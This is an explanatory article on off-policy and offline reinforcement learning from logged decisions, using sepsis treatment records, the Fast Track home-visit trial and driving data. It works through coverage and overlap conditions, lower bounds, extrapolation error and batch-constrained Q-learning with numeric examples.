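# Off-policy learning from logged data in healthcare, education and autonomous driving

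## What is off-policy learning, and why do hospitals, schools and roads need it?

Off-policy learning derives a rule for making decisions from records of decisions made under a different rule. For example, a hospital has years of records of what its doctors gave patients and how those patients fared. A researcher may try to work out from these records whether another way of dosing would have saved more lives, without giving anyone an experimental dose. Off-policy learning is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for sequences of actions that maximize a measured reward over time. Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. In medicine, education and driving, the errors could harm patients, pupils and other road users, so researchers in these fields use existing data.

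### The basic terms, through one hospital example

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust both doses repeatedly during a stay. The right doses are hard to judge because fluid that helps now can later collect in the tissues and harm the organs. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis treatment as its running example, with the records of 19,275 patients from a research database.

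Gottesman and colleagues divided each hospital stay into four-hour steps. The *state* at a step is the information the decision rule uses, which here was built from 47 features, including demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the choice made at that step. They sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each (none, and four bands that split the doses doctors had prescribed into quarters), which gives 25 possible combinations. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows an action. It was zero at every step except the last, where it was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. A *trajectory* is one whole stay, written out in order as states, actions and rewards.

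A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, denoted $\pi(a \mid s)$. A policy doesn't have to be written down. Two doctors who see the same readings may choose different doses, and how often a hospital's doctors choose each dose for given readings amounts to a policy. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the logged data, and the *target policy* is the one a researcher wants to learn or assess.

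The *value* of a policy is the total reward to expect if doctors followed it:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' own policy. With 21% of the patients dying, the average final reward was 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. Stays lasted 13 steps on average and the discount factor was 0.95, so multiplying 58 by $0.95^{13}$, about 0.51, gives a value of about 30. If every patient had survived, the value would have been about 51. Each percentage point of mortality therefore lowers the value by about one point.

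Comparing single doses takes a finer quantity. The *Q-function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give in essentially this form:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

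The symbol $s'$ stands for the state four hours later, $P$ for the probabilities of the states that can follow, and $a'$ for the next action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a high dose of vasopressor is equally likely to lead to a stable condition worth 70 or a poor one worth 10. The immediate reward is zero, so the Q-value of the high dose is 0.95 × 40 = 38. Working backwards from the end of the stay, a researcher can value a dose given in the first hours, even though the only reward comes at the end. If we replace the average over next actions with the maximum, the equation describes the best possible policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

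Records of one policy can be used to learn about another because the policy enters the equation only through the choice of $a'$. The probabilities $P$ describe how patients respond to doses, and a given dose has the same effect on a given patient whoever chose it. This reasoning assumes that the state contains all past information relevant to what happens next (the Markov property). Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that if the state lacks some of this information, one can build a fuller state that summarises the patient's history.

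### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

An on-policy method learns only from data that the current version of its policy has collected, so it must collect new data after each revision. An off-policy method can also use data from other policies, such as earlier versions of its own policy or a human expert. Levine and colleagues describe the classic off-policy setup, in which every version of the policy adds its experience to a growing store, called the replay buffer, and the next version learns from the whole store. The policy therefore keeps acting in the world throughout training. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, the data set stays fixed during training, and the policy acts for the first time when training is over.

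Learning is off-policy when the decisions in the data were made by a policy other than the one being learned, and offline when the learner can't collect more data. Learning a new dosing policy from an archive of doctors' decisions is both off-policy and offline.

Without new data, a learner cannot test and correct its mistaken estimates. Suppose it overrates some unusual dose. If it can still act, it will eventually try the dose, see the poor result and correct the estimate, but offline the error remains. Google's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that off-policy algorithms can in principle learn from fixed data but generally succeed only when they also interact with the environment. Riachi and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, converges to the right values if it visits every combination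 of state and action infinitely often. No hospital archive comes close to that. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central danger of the offline setting is that the learner must estimate the consequences of actions it has never seen. This makes coverage, the extent to which the log contains what the target policy would do, a question to settle early.

Offline learning and supervised learning both start from a fixed data set, but a supervised learner also receives the right answer with each example, such as the diagnosis for a photograph of a skin lesion. A treatment record shows what the doctor did and how the stay ended, but the doctor may have chosen badly. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to copy the logged actions, so it aims only to match past practice. Improving on past practice requires predicting what would happen under a different course of action, which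 Levine and colleagues say is what makes offline learning difficult.

### The limits on exploration

Exploration means taking an action other than the one that currently looks best, to learn what it does. A common method is to occasionally choose an action at random. This does almost no harm in games and simulated robotics, but in sepsis treatment it would mean giving a patient in shock a randomly chosen dose.

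A doctor may not withhold a treatment believed to work, or give one believed to be harmful, just to learn from the result. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians hesitate to treat patients even with a fully trained policy, and that using a half-trained one "would be out of the question". Gottesman and colleagues add that nobody should experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the proposed strategy may be better than current practice. Some of that evidence has to exist before the first patient receives the new treatment, and the obvious place to look for it is in logged data from earlier patients.

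In schools the harm is slower and easier to overlook. A pupil who spends a year on a badly chosen sequence of lessons cannot get that year back. Each course also ends in a single exam, so trial and error over whole courses would yield only one result per pupil per year, far too few for a method that typically fails thousands of times before it succeeds.

Driving, by contrast, produces plenty of data, but most of it is the wrong kind. The most important situations for training a driving policy, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, are rare in ordinary traffic. Developers can't stage them there with real people, so they rely on simulators. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulation in robotics and driving partly as a sign that offline methods were still weak in 2020, since a method that learned well from recorded driving would often remove the need to build a detailed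 simulator by hand.

These constraints still allow some exploration. Where experts are undecided between two treatments, a trial that assigns them randomly deprives nobody of care known to be better. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) discusses trials that randomise treatment at each decision point, with probabilities that may depend on the patient's history so far. Murphy also proposed trials designed specifically for developing rules for such sequences of decisions. Exploration is also easier to justify when the stakes are low. For example, a phone application that encourages people to walk can randomly decide, several times a day, whether to send a prompt. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial, and Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that such interventions can permit rapid randomisation that would be unethical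 for a high-risk treatment.

Whether exploration is acceptable depends on how much harm a single action can do and how unsure the experts are. Both vary within a domain as well as between domains. The table compares typical cases.

| | Healthcare | Education | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Clinicians, guided by protocols and their own judgement | Teachers, or tutoring software that selects the next exercise or hint | Human drivers, or a test vehicle's software under supervision |
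| Are the action probabilities known? | Rarely; researchers estimate them from the records | Not for teachers; yes where software chose at random and stored the probabilities | Not for human drivers; sometimes for software |
| When the outcome appears | From hours (blood pressure) to months (survival) | From seconds (an answer) to a year or more (an examination) | Usually within seconds, but serious crashes are very rare |
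| What is missing from the record | Bedside impressions, the patient's wishes, reasons for a choice | Motivation, help at home, what happened away from the screen | Where the driver was looking, other people's intentions, objects hidden from the sensors |
| Is limited randomisation possible? | Yes, where experts are undecided or the stakes are low | Often, for hints and the order of exercises; seldom for a whole year's teaching | In simulation and on closed tracks; in traffic only between options already judged safe |

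Action probabilities matter because many methods for estimating a policy's value divide by them. Tutoring software that chooses hints at random can record the exact probability of each choice, but an intensive-care record contains only the dose given, not how likely the doctor was to choose another. Records can also omit confounders, which are factors that influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, if the record omits how sick patients were, a treatment reserved for the sickest can look deadly.

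### Where the field came from

Statisticians worked on the problem long before it had its present name. From 1986 onwards, James Robins developed methods for estimating the effects of treatments that change over time, using both experimental and observational data. Building on this, Murphy set out to estimate the best *dynamic treatment regime*, a list of decision rules, one for each time interval, that adjust treatment to a person's changing condition. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy. Murphy's method starts from the same backward reasoning as the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. Traditional work of that kind assumed that an expert could supply the probabilities of every outcome under every decision. She wanted to estimate the rules from data when those probabilities were unknown. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) names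 her paper and one by Robins from 2004 as the pioneering works.

Fast Track, the randomised trial that prompted Murphy's paper, tested a programme for children whose behaviour in kindergarten put them at risk of later conduct disorders and drug use. The programme included home visits, but its designers worried that too many would make families dependent or label them. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, with low scores for greater need. A score of 8 or less brought 16 visits in the next semester, a score from 9 to 16 brought 8, and a higher score brought 4. This rule is a complete policy, and Murphy reports that the designers had very little guidance on how to formulate it.

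Fast Track also shows what logged data can lack. The trial randomised which children entered the programme, so it could test the programme as a whole, but it did not vary the visiting rule. If staff had followed the rule exactly, no needy family would have received only 4 visits, and there would have been nothing to compare 16 visits with. In practice, staff also used their own judgement. *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes* (Murphy, Van Der Lann and Robins, 2001) describes the result as an unplanned selection of treatment on top of the planned one. These departures from the rule provide the missing comparisons, but staff may have had reasons for them that the scores do not capture.

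Computer scientists came to learning from fixed data by a different route. Levine and colleagues trace the term *batch reinforcement learning* to papers from 2005 by Ernst and colleagues and by Riedmiller. These used fitted Q-iteration, which computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the best policy on the stored data, fits a regression to the results, and repeats. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" was confusing, since it can also describe a learner that takes in one batch, updates, and collects the next. Their tutorial appeared in May 2020, and Levine and Kumar's tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) followed in December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Earlier batch methods had mostly been used on small problems with simple models. Deep neural networks raised the hope that large archives of decisions would improve decision-making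 as much as large archives of pictures had improved image recognition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives "offline" and "batch" as synonyms.

### Two tasks: learning a policy and valuing one

Researchers use logged data either to learn a policy, by searching for the target policy with the highest value, or to estimate the value of a policy that somebody has already specified. The specified policy need not come from an algorithm. For example, a school authority might ask what would have happened if Fast Track had given 12 visits instead of 16.

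Off-policy evaluation estimates the average result a policy would produce, using trajectories in which doctors often did something else. Researchers need it because they can't freely test a policy by having doctors follow it for many patients and averaging the results. Many learning algorithms also depend on evaluation. They alternate between estimating the Q-function of the current policy and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, so errors in the estimates lead to errors in the learned policy. After learning is finished, a hospital considering the policy still needs an estimate of its value before any patient receives a dose it recommends.

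## What can logged data say about actions that were rarely or never taken?

A log gives direct evidence about an action only where somebody took it. To value a target policy $\pi$ from data that a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced, a researcher needs

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{wherever} \quad \pi(a \mid s) > 0$$

in every state the target policy can reach. This is the *coverage condition*, and it runs one way only. Doctors may have done things that the target policy never would, and those records do no harm. But if the target policy would withhold a drug from some kind of patient, then some patients of that kind must have gone without it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that a behaviour policy that gives every action a fair chance at random satisfies the condition for any target policy, provided there are few actions. Hospitals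 don't prescribe at random.

When the only choice is whether to treat a patient, the corresponding condition in causal inference, called *overlap*, applies to both options. It requires $0 < e(x) < 1$, where the *propensity score* $e(x)$ is the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics $x$ receives the treatment. A positive probability can still be too small to leave usable evidence. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish overlap from *strict overlap*, which requires $\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero.

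### A log of 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 600 had a mild form. Doctors treated 60 of these and left 540 untreated, and 95% of each group survived. The other 400 had a severe form. Doctors treated 398 of them, of whom 70% survived, and left 2 untreated. A severe patient's true chance of surviving without treatment is 40%, but two untreated patients are too few to estimate it from the log.

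Both untreated severe patients survive in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of such logs. The survival rate for severe patients is then 100% without treatment and 70% with it, so a naive learner that only compares survival rates withholds treatment from them. It predicts that 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 100 = 97% of all patients will survive under this policy. Only 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73% would survive, compared with 85% if doctors kept treating severe patients, which means 120 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

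The estimate behind this mistake is correct on average. Over many such logs, the untreated survival rate is 0% in 36% of them, 50% in 48% and 100% in 16%, which averages 40%. But only an overestimate can change the decision. When both patients die, the estimate is 40 points too low, and the learner still correctly treats severe patients. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours actions with few records. In a log with 25 possible doses and hundreds of states, there are many chances for a few lucky patients to make a bad dose look good. The policy that Gottesman and colleagues learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The mistake becomes much rarer with more records, since the survival rate among 20 untreated severe patients would exceed 70% in only about one log in 600.

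This log satisfies the overlap condition because 2 out of 400 is more than zero. But strict overlap holds only for $\eta$ up to 0.005, and any method that reweights the log to imitate a policy of treating nobody must give each of the 2 untreated patients a weight of 200. If doctors withhold treatment from one severe patient in 200, about 13% of logs with 400 severe patients will contain no untreated severe patients.

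### What remains when nobody took the action

Now suppose the doctors had treated all 400 severe patients, and a researcher wants to know the survival rate under "treat nobody". The mild patients contribute 0.6 × 95 = 57 percentage points. The severe patients could contribute anything from 0 to 40, because none of them went untreated, so the survival rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Treating only the severe patients gives 85%, which falls inside that range, so the researcher cannot tell from the log which policy is better.

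Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) build a general method on this split in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They estimate the part of the value that comes from patients with overlap in the usual way, and bound the rest using the lowest and highest possible outcomes, an approach they trace to Manski (1990). The interval's width is the share of patients without overlap times the range of the outcome, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points, and more records from the same doctors would not narrow it.

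Only an assumption can narrow the range of possible outcomes for an action that was never taken. Khan and colleagues focus on smoothness, the assumption that patients with similar characteristics have similar expected outcomes. Suppose a severity score runs from 0 to 10, doctors left some patients untreated at scores up to 4 but treated everyone above that, and 80% of the untreated patients at 4 survived. If untreated survival changes by at most 5 percentage points per unit of severity, then at a score of 7 it lies between 65% and 95%. If it can change by 10 points per unit, the range widens to between 50% and 100%. Khan and colleagues recommend varying this limit to see how far a conclusion depends on it. On two partly simulated data sets, their bounds were valid and tighter than bounds without the smoothness assumption. But nobody can check the assumption at scores where every patient was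 treated. If untreated survival dropped sharply at a score of 6, the assumption would fail and the range calculated for a score of 7 could be wrong.

A researcher can also change the question. They can drop the severe patients from the analysis, which statisticians call trimming, and still get a sound answer about the mild ones. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, describes another option, a new policy that only shifts the odds of actions doctors already chose. Doubling the odds of treatment, for example, would raise the treated share of mild patients from 10% to about 18% and leave a group that doctors always treated at 100%. Such a policy never takes an action missing from the log, but it differs from the policy the researcher first asked about.

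### How gaps grow with the number of decisions

Each of the 1,000 patients faced one decision. When a stay involves many decisions, the full trajectory is direct evidence about a target policy only if the doctors did what that policy would have done at every step. If they agree with it 80% of the time, independently at each step, then $0.8^{18}$, or about 1.8%, of 18-step trajectories match in full, compared with 41% of 4-step trajectories. Full matches are therefore few and come disproportionately from short stays.

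Gottesman and colleagues found both effects in the sepsis records. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, on average only 25 had received the learned policy's choice at every step (a crude measure of the effective sample size). Those patients' stays lasted 3.7 steps on average, little more than a quarter of the usual length. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched every step of treatment for only 167 patients.

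Jiang and Xie describe the general case, in which the target policy is at most $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ times as likely as the behaviour policy to choose any action. Over $H$ steps, it can then be up to $(C_{\mathcal{A}})^H$ times as likely to produce a given sequence. Estimates that weight whole trajectories need a number of trajectories proportional to that figure to guarantee a given accuracy. They call this the *curse of horizon* and show with a small example that it can arise even when the problem is easy. The example has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses between the actions by coin flip, and the target policy always takes the first. Over 18 steps the ratio reaches $2^{18}$, or 262,144, but averaging the rewards that followed the first action gives the answer. This works because every sequence passes through the same state, so a record of one step is informative whatever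 came before it.

### The density ratio, and how much a log has to cover

A measure of coverage that uses this fact compares single steps instead of whole trajectories. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Let $d^{D}(s,a)$ be the share of logged steps with state $s$ and action $a$. The *density ratio* is $d^{\pi}/d^{D}$, and its largest value, $C_{\pi}$, is the *concentrability coefficient*. In the coin-flip example it is 2, however many steps there are. For one method of estimating the Q-function, Jiang and Xie derive an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C_{\pi}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of logged steps, so a coefficient of 200 requires 200 times as many logged steps as a coefficient of 1 for the same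 guarantee. The bound relies on the Markov property and on a condition on the model that is hard to do without, as the lower bounds below show.

For the 1,000 patients, the ratios look like this:

| | Share of the log | Share if doctors treat nobody | Ratio | Share if doctors treat only the severe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 54% | 60% | 1.1 | 60% | 1.1 |
| Mild, treated | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
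| Severe, untreated | 0.2% | 40% | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Severe, treated | 39.8% | 0% | 0 | 40% | 1.0 |

The theory has two coverage conditions because the same log can be excellent for valuing one policy and almost useless for valuing another. *All-policy concentrability* requires the ratio to stay below a fixed constant for every possible policy. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes this informally as the data covering every state and action as well as any other policy would, up to a constant factor. *Single-policy concentrability* requires this for only one good policy, usually the best one. The log above meets the second condition, with a largest ratio of 1.1. It meets the first only with a constant of 200, and would not meet it at all if it contained no untreated severe patients.

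According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that the single-policy condition is enough when the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ is finite. A learner can come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's value using on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2C^{*}/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $C^{*}$ is the largest ratio for the best policy.

The condition is also necessary, and *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) has a short proof. Suppose there are three drugs and the log contains only the first, which always gave a reward of 0. The second drug might give 1 and the third 0, or the reverse. The log is the same in both cases, so any algorithm falls short of the best drug by at least 1/2 on average in one of them. The survey adds that without coverage of the best policy,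 no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. This is true in the worst case, such as this one, where every patient received the same drug, but if doctors varied their choices, a learner can still find the best of the drugs they tried.

The single-policy condition is hard to check in practice because it concerns the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. A researcher can check how well the log covers the policy an algorithm has produced, but not whether there is a better policy that the log doesn't cover.

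### A shift in actions leads to a shift in states

The density ratio is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} = \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{D}(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

The right-hand factor measures how differently the two policies act in the same state, and the left-hand factor measures how much more often the target policy reaches that state. The difference in actions causes the difference in how often states are reached, which can be far larger.

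Suppose doctors give a low dose of fluid at 20% of steps, choosing independently each time, and the target policy always gives the low dose. The log has plenty of low doses at each step, and the action ratio is only 5. But only about 6 stays in 100,000 reach the state of having had six low doses in a row. The target policy takes every patient to that state, so the state ratio is $5^6$, or 15,625. In a real hospital the state would be even rarer, because doctors who saw a patient becoming dehydrated would raise the dose. Checking that doctors sometimes took each recommended action will not reveal how little data the log has on the states the target policy reaches.

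Researchers usually hope that a model will fill these gaps. They describe each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and fit a formula that predicts the Q-value from them. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied the limits of this approach under two generous assumptions: a linear formula fits the Q-function of every policy exactly, and the log varies as evenly as possible across all $d$ features. Ordinary regression would then predict well everywhere if there were only one decision. But they proved that with $H$ decisions, there are problems where any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value even roughly.

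The proof constructs such a problem. Each step has $d/2$ ordinary states, where the log contains both actions equally often, and one special state that the log never contains. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its Q-value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the average Q-value of one of the actions in the ordinary states. That action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state. A small error about the last step therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ each time the calculation moves back a step. With 20 features and 10 steps, the total factor is 100,000. The policy is then worth 0 if the final reward, which is either +1 or −1, averages exactly 0, and worth 1 if it averages 0.00001. Telling those averages apart takes on the order of ten billion samples.

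The log in this construction contains every action in each state it covers, but some states are missing. Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that covering the states is not enough either. In their problems, the density ratio is at most 16 for every policy, there are only two actions, and the researcher knows that the right Q-function is one of two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least with the cube root of the number of states, which has no practical limit in a record with continuous measurements. The difficulty arises because the log also includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations about where actions lead. A second theorem covers logs that real policies could have produced. For these logs, the number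 of samples needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially in the coverage constant or the effective number of steps.

Both results concern worst cases, and a hospital's data may be easier to learn from. But they show that covering the features, or even the states, is not enough for a general guarantee when the model can represent the right answer. A further assumption is needed. Wang and colleagues show that it suffices for the log to be close enough to what the target policy would produce. The common alternative is *completeness*, which requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function the model can represent gives a function it can also represent. Jiang and Xie explain that, with completeness, a linear model needs data only along the feature directions that the target policy uses, even if the density ratio is infinite. But completeness is hard to argue for, because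 adding a single function to a complete model can make it incomplete, whereas in most of statistics a richer model is at least as capable of fitting the truth.

### Why more detailed records make overlap harder

Researchers who work with medical records usually want as many patient characteristics as possible, because recording more makes it less likely that doctors' choices depended on something unrecorded. D'Amour and colleagues point out that additional characteristics also make the treatment easier to predict, and a treatment that can be predicted perfectly has no overlap. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents this as a tension between the field's two main assumptions.

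Suppose both untreated severe patients in the log of 1,000 were allergic to the drug. If the record omits allergies, those 2 appear to show how severe patients in general fare without treatment, which may be misleading. If the record includes allergies, analysts can avoid this mistake, but they will also find that every severe patient without an allergy received the drug, so the log never contained evidence of how those patients fare without it.

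D'Amour and colleagues derive how quickly the requirement tightens as the number of characteristics grows. Suppose half of all patients receive the treatment, each patient's probability of receiving it is between 10% and 90%, and the characteristics are independent. With 10 characteristics, the treated and untreated groups can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on the average characteristic. The limit falls to 0.27 with 100 characteristics and 0.08 with 1,000. Doctors who give a drug mainly to sicker patients will easily produce larger differences than that. Correlated characteristics loosen the limit because they carry less separate information.

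Strict overlap can also be checked by predicting who received the treatment. If it holds with bound $\eta$, no algorithm can make that prediction with accuracy above $1-\eta$. In the log of 1,000 patients, guessing "treated" for the severe and "untreated" for the mild is right 938 times, so $\eta$ can be at most 0.062. If the best possible predictor is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of patients can have a treatment probability between 10% and 90%, so a researcher who trims the log to that range must discard at least 90% of patients.

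Leaving out some characteristics can increase overlap. For example, which doctor was on duty may predict the treatment without otherwise affecting survival, in which case a researcher can omit it without losing anything. D'Amour and colleagues favour developing methods that remove information about how patients came to be treated but keep whatever also affects the outcome. Deciding which characteristics are safe to drop requires knowledge of the disease and the ward.

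### Why the gaps are systematic

A larger log won't fill these gaps, because people avoid actions for reasons, and the same reasons apply to the next thousand patients. More patients would help if severe cases went untreated by chance, since ten times as many patients would then bring about 20 such cases instead of 2. A treatment guideline removes the same comparisons from every hospital that obeys it, as the visiting rule in Fast Track would have done if staff had followed it strictly. Careful drivers brake early, so millions of kilometres of their driving contain few examples of what happens when a driver brakes late. If every school teaches fractions before ratios, data from more pupils won't show the effect of the reverse order.

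Severity of illness also makes some actions rare in the data, even without a written rule. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies patients whose hearts depend on a small pump, which doctors turn down step by step as the patient recovers. The data include few cases where the pump runs at a low level and the patient is unstable, because doctors aim to lower support only while the patient remains stable. Those cases are the most important ones for learning a weaning policy that avoids turning the pump down too soon.

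When an action is missing from the log, the data don't show whether it is harmful or merely unusual. Nobody should turn down an unstable patient's pump to find out, but teaching ratios first might do no harm. An algorithm that searches for high estimated values cannot use the log to distinguish these cases. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) notes that estimation errors grow when the search favours poorly supported actions, and describes pessimism, which optimises a cautious estimate of a policy's value, as a response. Pessimism protects against choosing such actions by mistake but provides no evidence about them.

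New evidence has to come from people who acted differently or from deliberate randomisation. The first source could be a hospital with another protocol, or doctors working before a guideline changed, but pooling their records is risky because their patients may differ too. As an example of the second, Jiang and Xie mention that some industrial systems that make one-off decisions add a little randomness to their choices so that their logs stay useful for evaluating other policies. For the 1,000 patients in the log, however, doctors could accept randomisation only in mild cases, where the log already covers the comparison.

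## How do learning algorithms avoid actions the data do not cover?

Ordinary Q-learning needs a value for every possible action, including those missing from the log. If the values are stored in a table, a missing entry keeps its initial value, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. A neural network instead extrapolates a value from other states and actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. Offline algorithms differ from ordinary Q-learning mainly in how they keep this error from affecting the policy.

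### How ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Q-learning goes through the logged steps again and again. For a step where action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, it computes the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum runs over all actions $a'$, whether or not any doctor took them in $s'$.

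In an invented example, doctors gave only low or medium doses of a drug in state $s'$, and a network has learned the correct Q-values for these, 50 and 60. For the high dose, which nobody gave, it returns 90 although the true value is 20, and the log contains no outcomes that could correct this estimate. The maximum selects the high dose, so the target for the preceding step is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 instead of 0.95 × 60 = 57. In the next round, the step before that gets a target of about 81 instead of 54, and the error spreads back towards the start of the stay. The finished policy recommends the high dose in $s'$ and, at earlier steps, the doses that lead patients to $s'$.

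Underestimates do less harm, as with the two untreated patients in the previous section, so most of the errors that enter the targets are overestimates.

The error can also compound, because when a network raises its estimate for one action, it tends to raise its estimates for similar ones. Suppose a patient's readings barely change from step to step, and the estimate for an unlogged dose is always 10% above the estimate for the logged one. With a discount factor of 0.95, each round then multiplies both estimates by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after 100 rounds they are about 80 times as large.

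Fujimoto and colleagues used simulated robots to show that a standard off-policy algorithm can fail when it learns from data that another policy collected. In one experiment, two learners trained on identical data, and the one that had not chosen the actions in the data performed much worse in every trial. In another, the learner trained on a million steps from an expert. It soon began to select actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

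### Restricting which actions the policy may take

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum over logged actions only. Fujimoto and colleagues' *batch-constrained Q-learning* does this with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. In the dosing example, the maximum now covers only the low and medium doses, and the target is the correct 57. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, if every action has a fixed result and the log consists of complete trajectories, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state.

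This guarantee doesn't hold in hospitals, because patients who receive the same dose don't all respond the same way. In the log of 1,000 patients from the previous section, doctors left 2 severe patients untreated. Those two records are enough to make "no treatment" a candidate, and the rule still picks it when both patients happen to survive.

Fujimoto and colleagues' practical version replaces the yes-or-no test with a model of the logged actions. The model proposes $n$ likely actions for a state, a second network can adjust each by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. With one proposal and no adjustment, the method amounts to behaviour cloning, and with unlimited proposals and adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The training targets also give more weight to the lower of two separately learned Q-values, which discourages the policy from moving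 towards unfamiliar states. On simulated robots, this was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. One log came from an expert who acted at random 30% of the time and imprecisely the rest, and the learned policy did far better than that expert. When the log came from an expert acting without this noise, plain behaviour cloning did best.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) for discrete actions, which outperformed all the earlier methods tested on the Atari games. It discards any action whose estimated probability is below a set fraction of the most common action's probability. Almost any such fraction would exclude "no treatment" for the severely ill patients, since doctors chose it for only 1 in 200 of them.

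A stricter medical variant allows only common treatments. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) fits a readable model of what clinicians do in each kind of patient state, then limits the new policy to the most frequent treatments in that state. The records therefore contain many decisions that match the policy, which makes its value easier to estimate. The policy can also reduce differences between doctors' choices that have no medical reason. Matsson applied the approach to records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis or sepsis.

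*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* sets the limit by counting. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$, and let $N_{\min}$ be a threshold. The new policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{wherever} \quad N(s,a) < N_{\min}$$

and it gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. With a threshold of 20, the policy would leave severe patients untreated exactly as often as the doctors did, 0.5% of the time, and treat the other 99.5%. The two lucky survivors would change nothing. For mild patients, both options exceed the threshold, so the policy is free to choose. The method needs states that recur often enough to count, which a record with dozens of continuous measurements does not have unless someone first groups similar patients.

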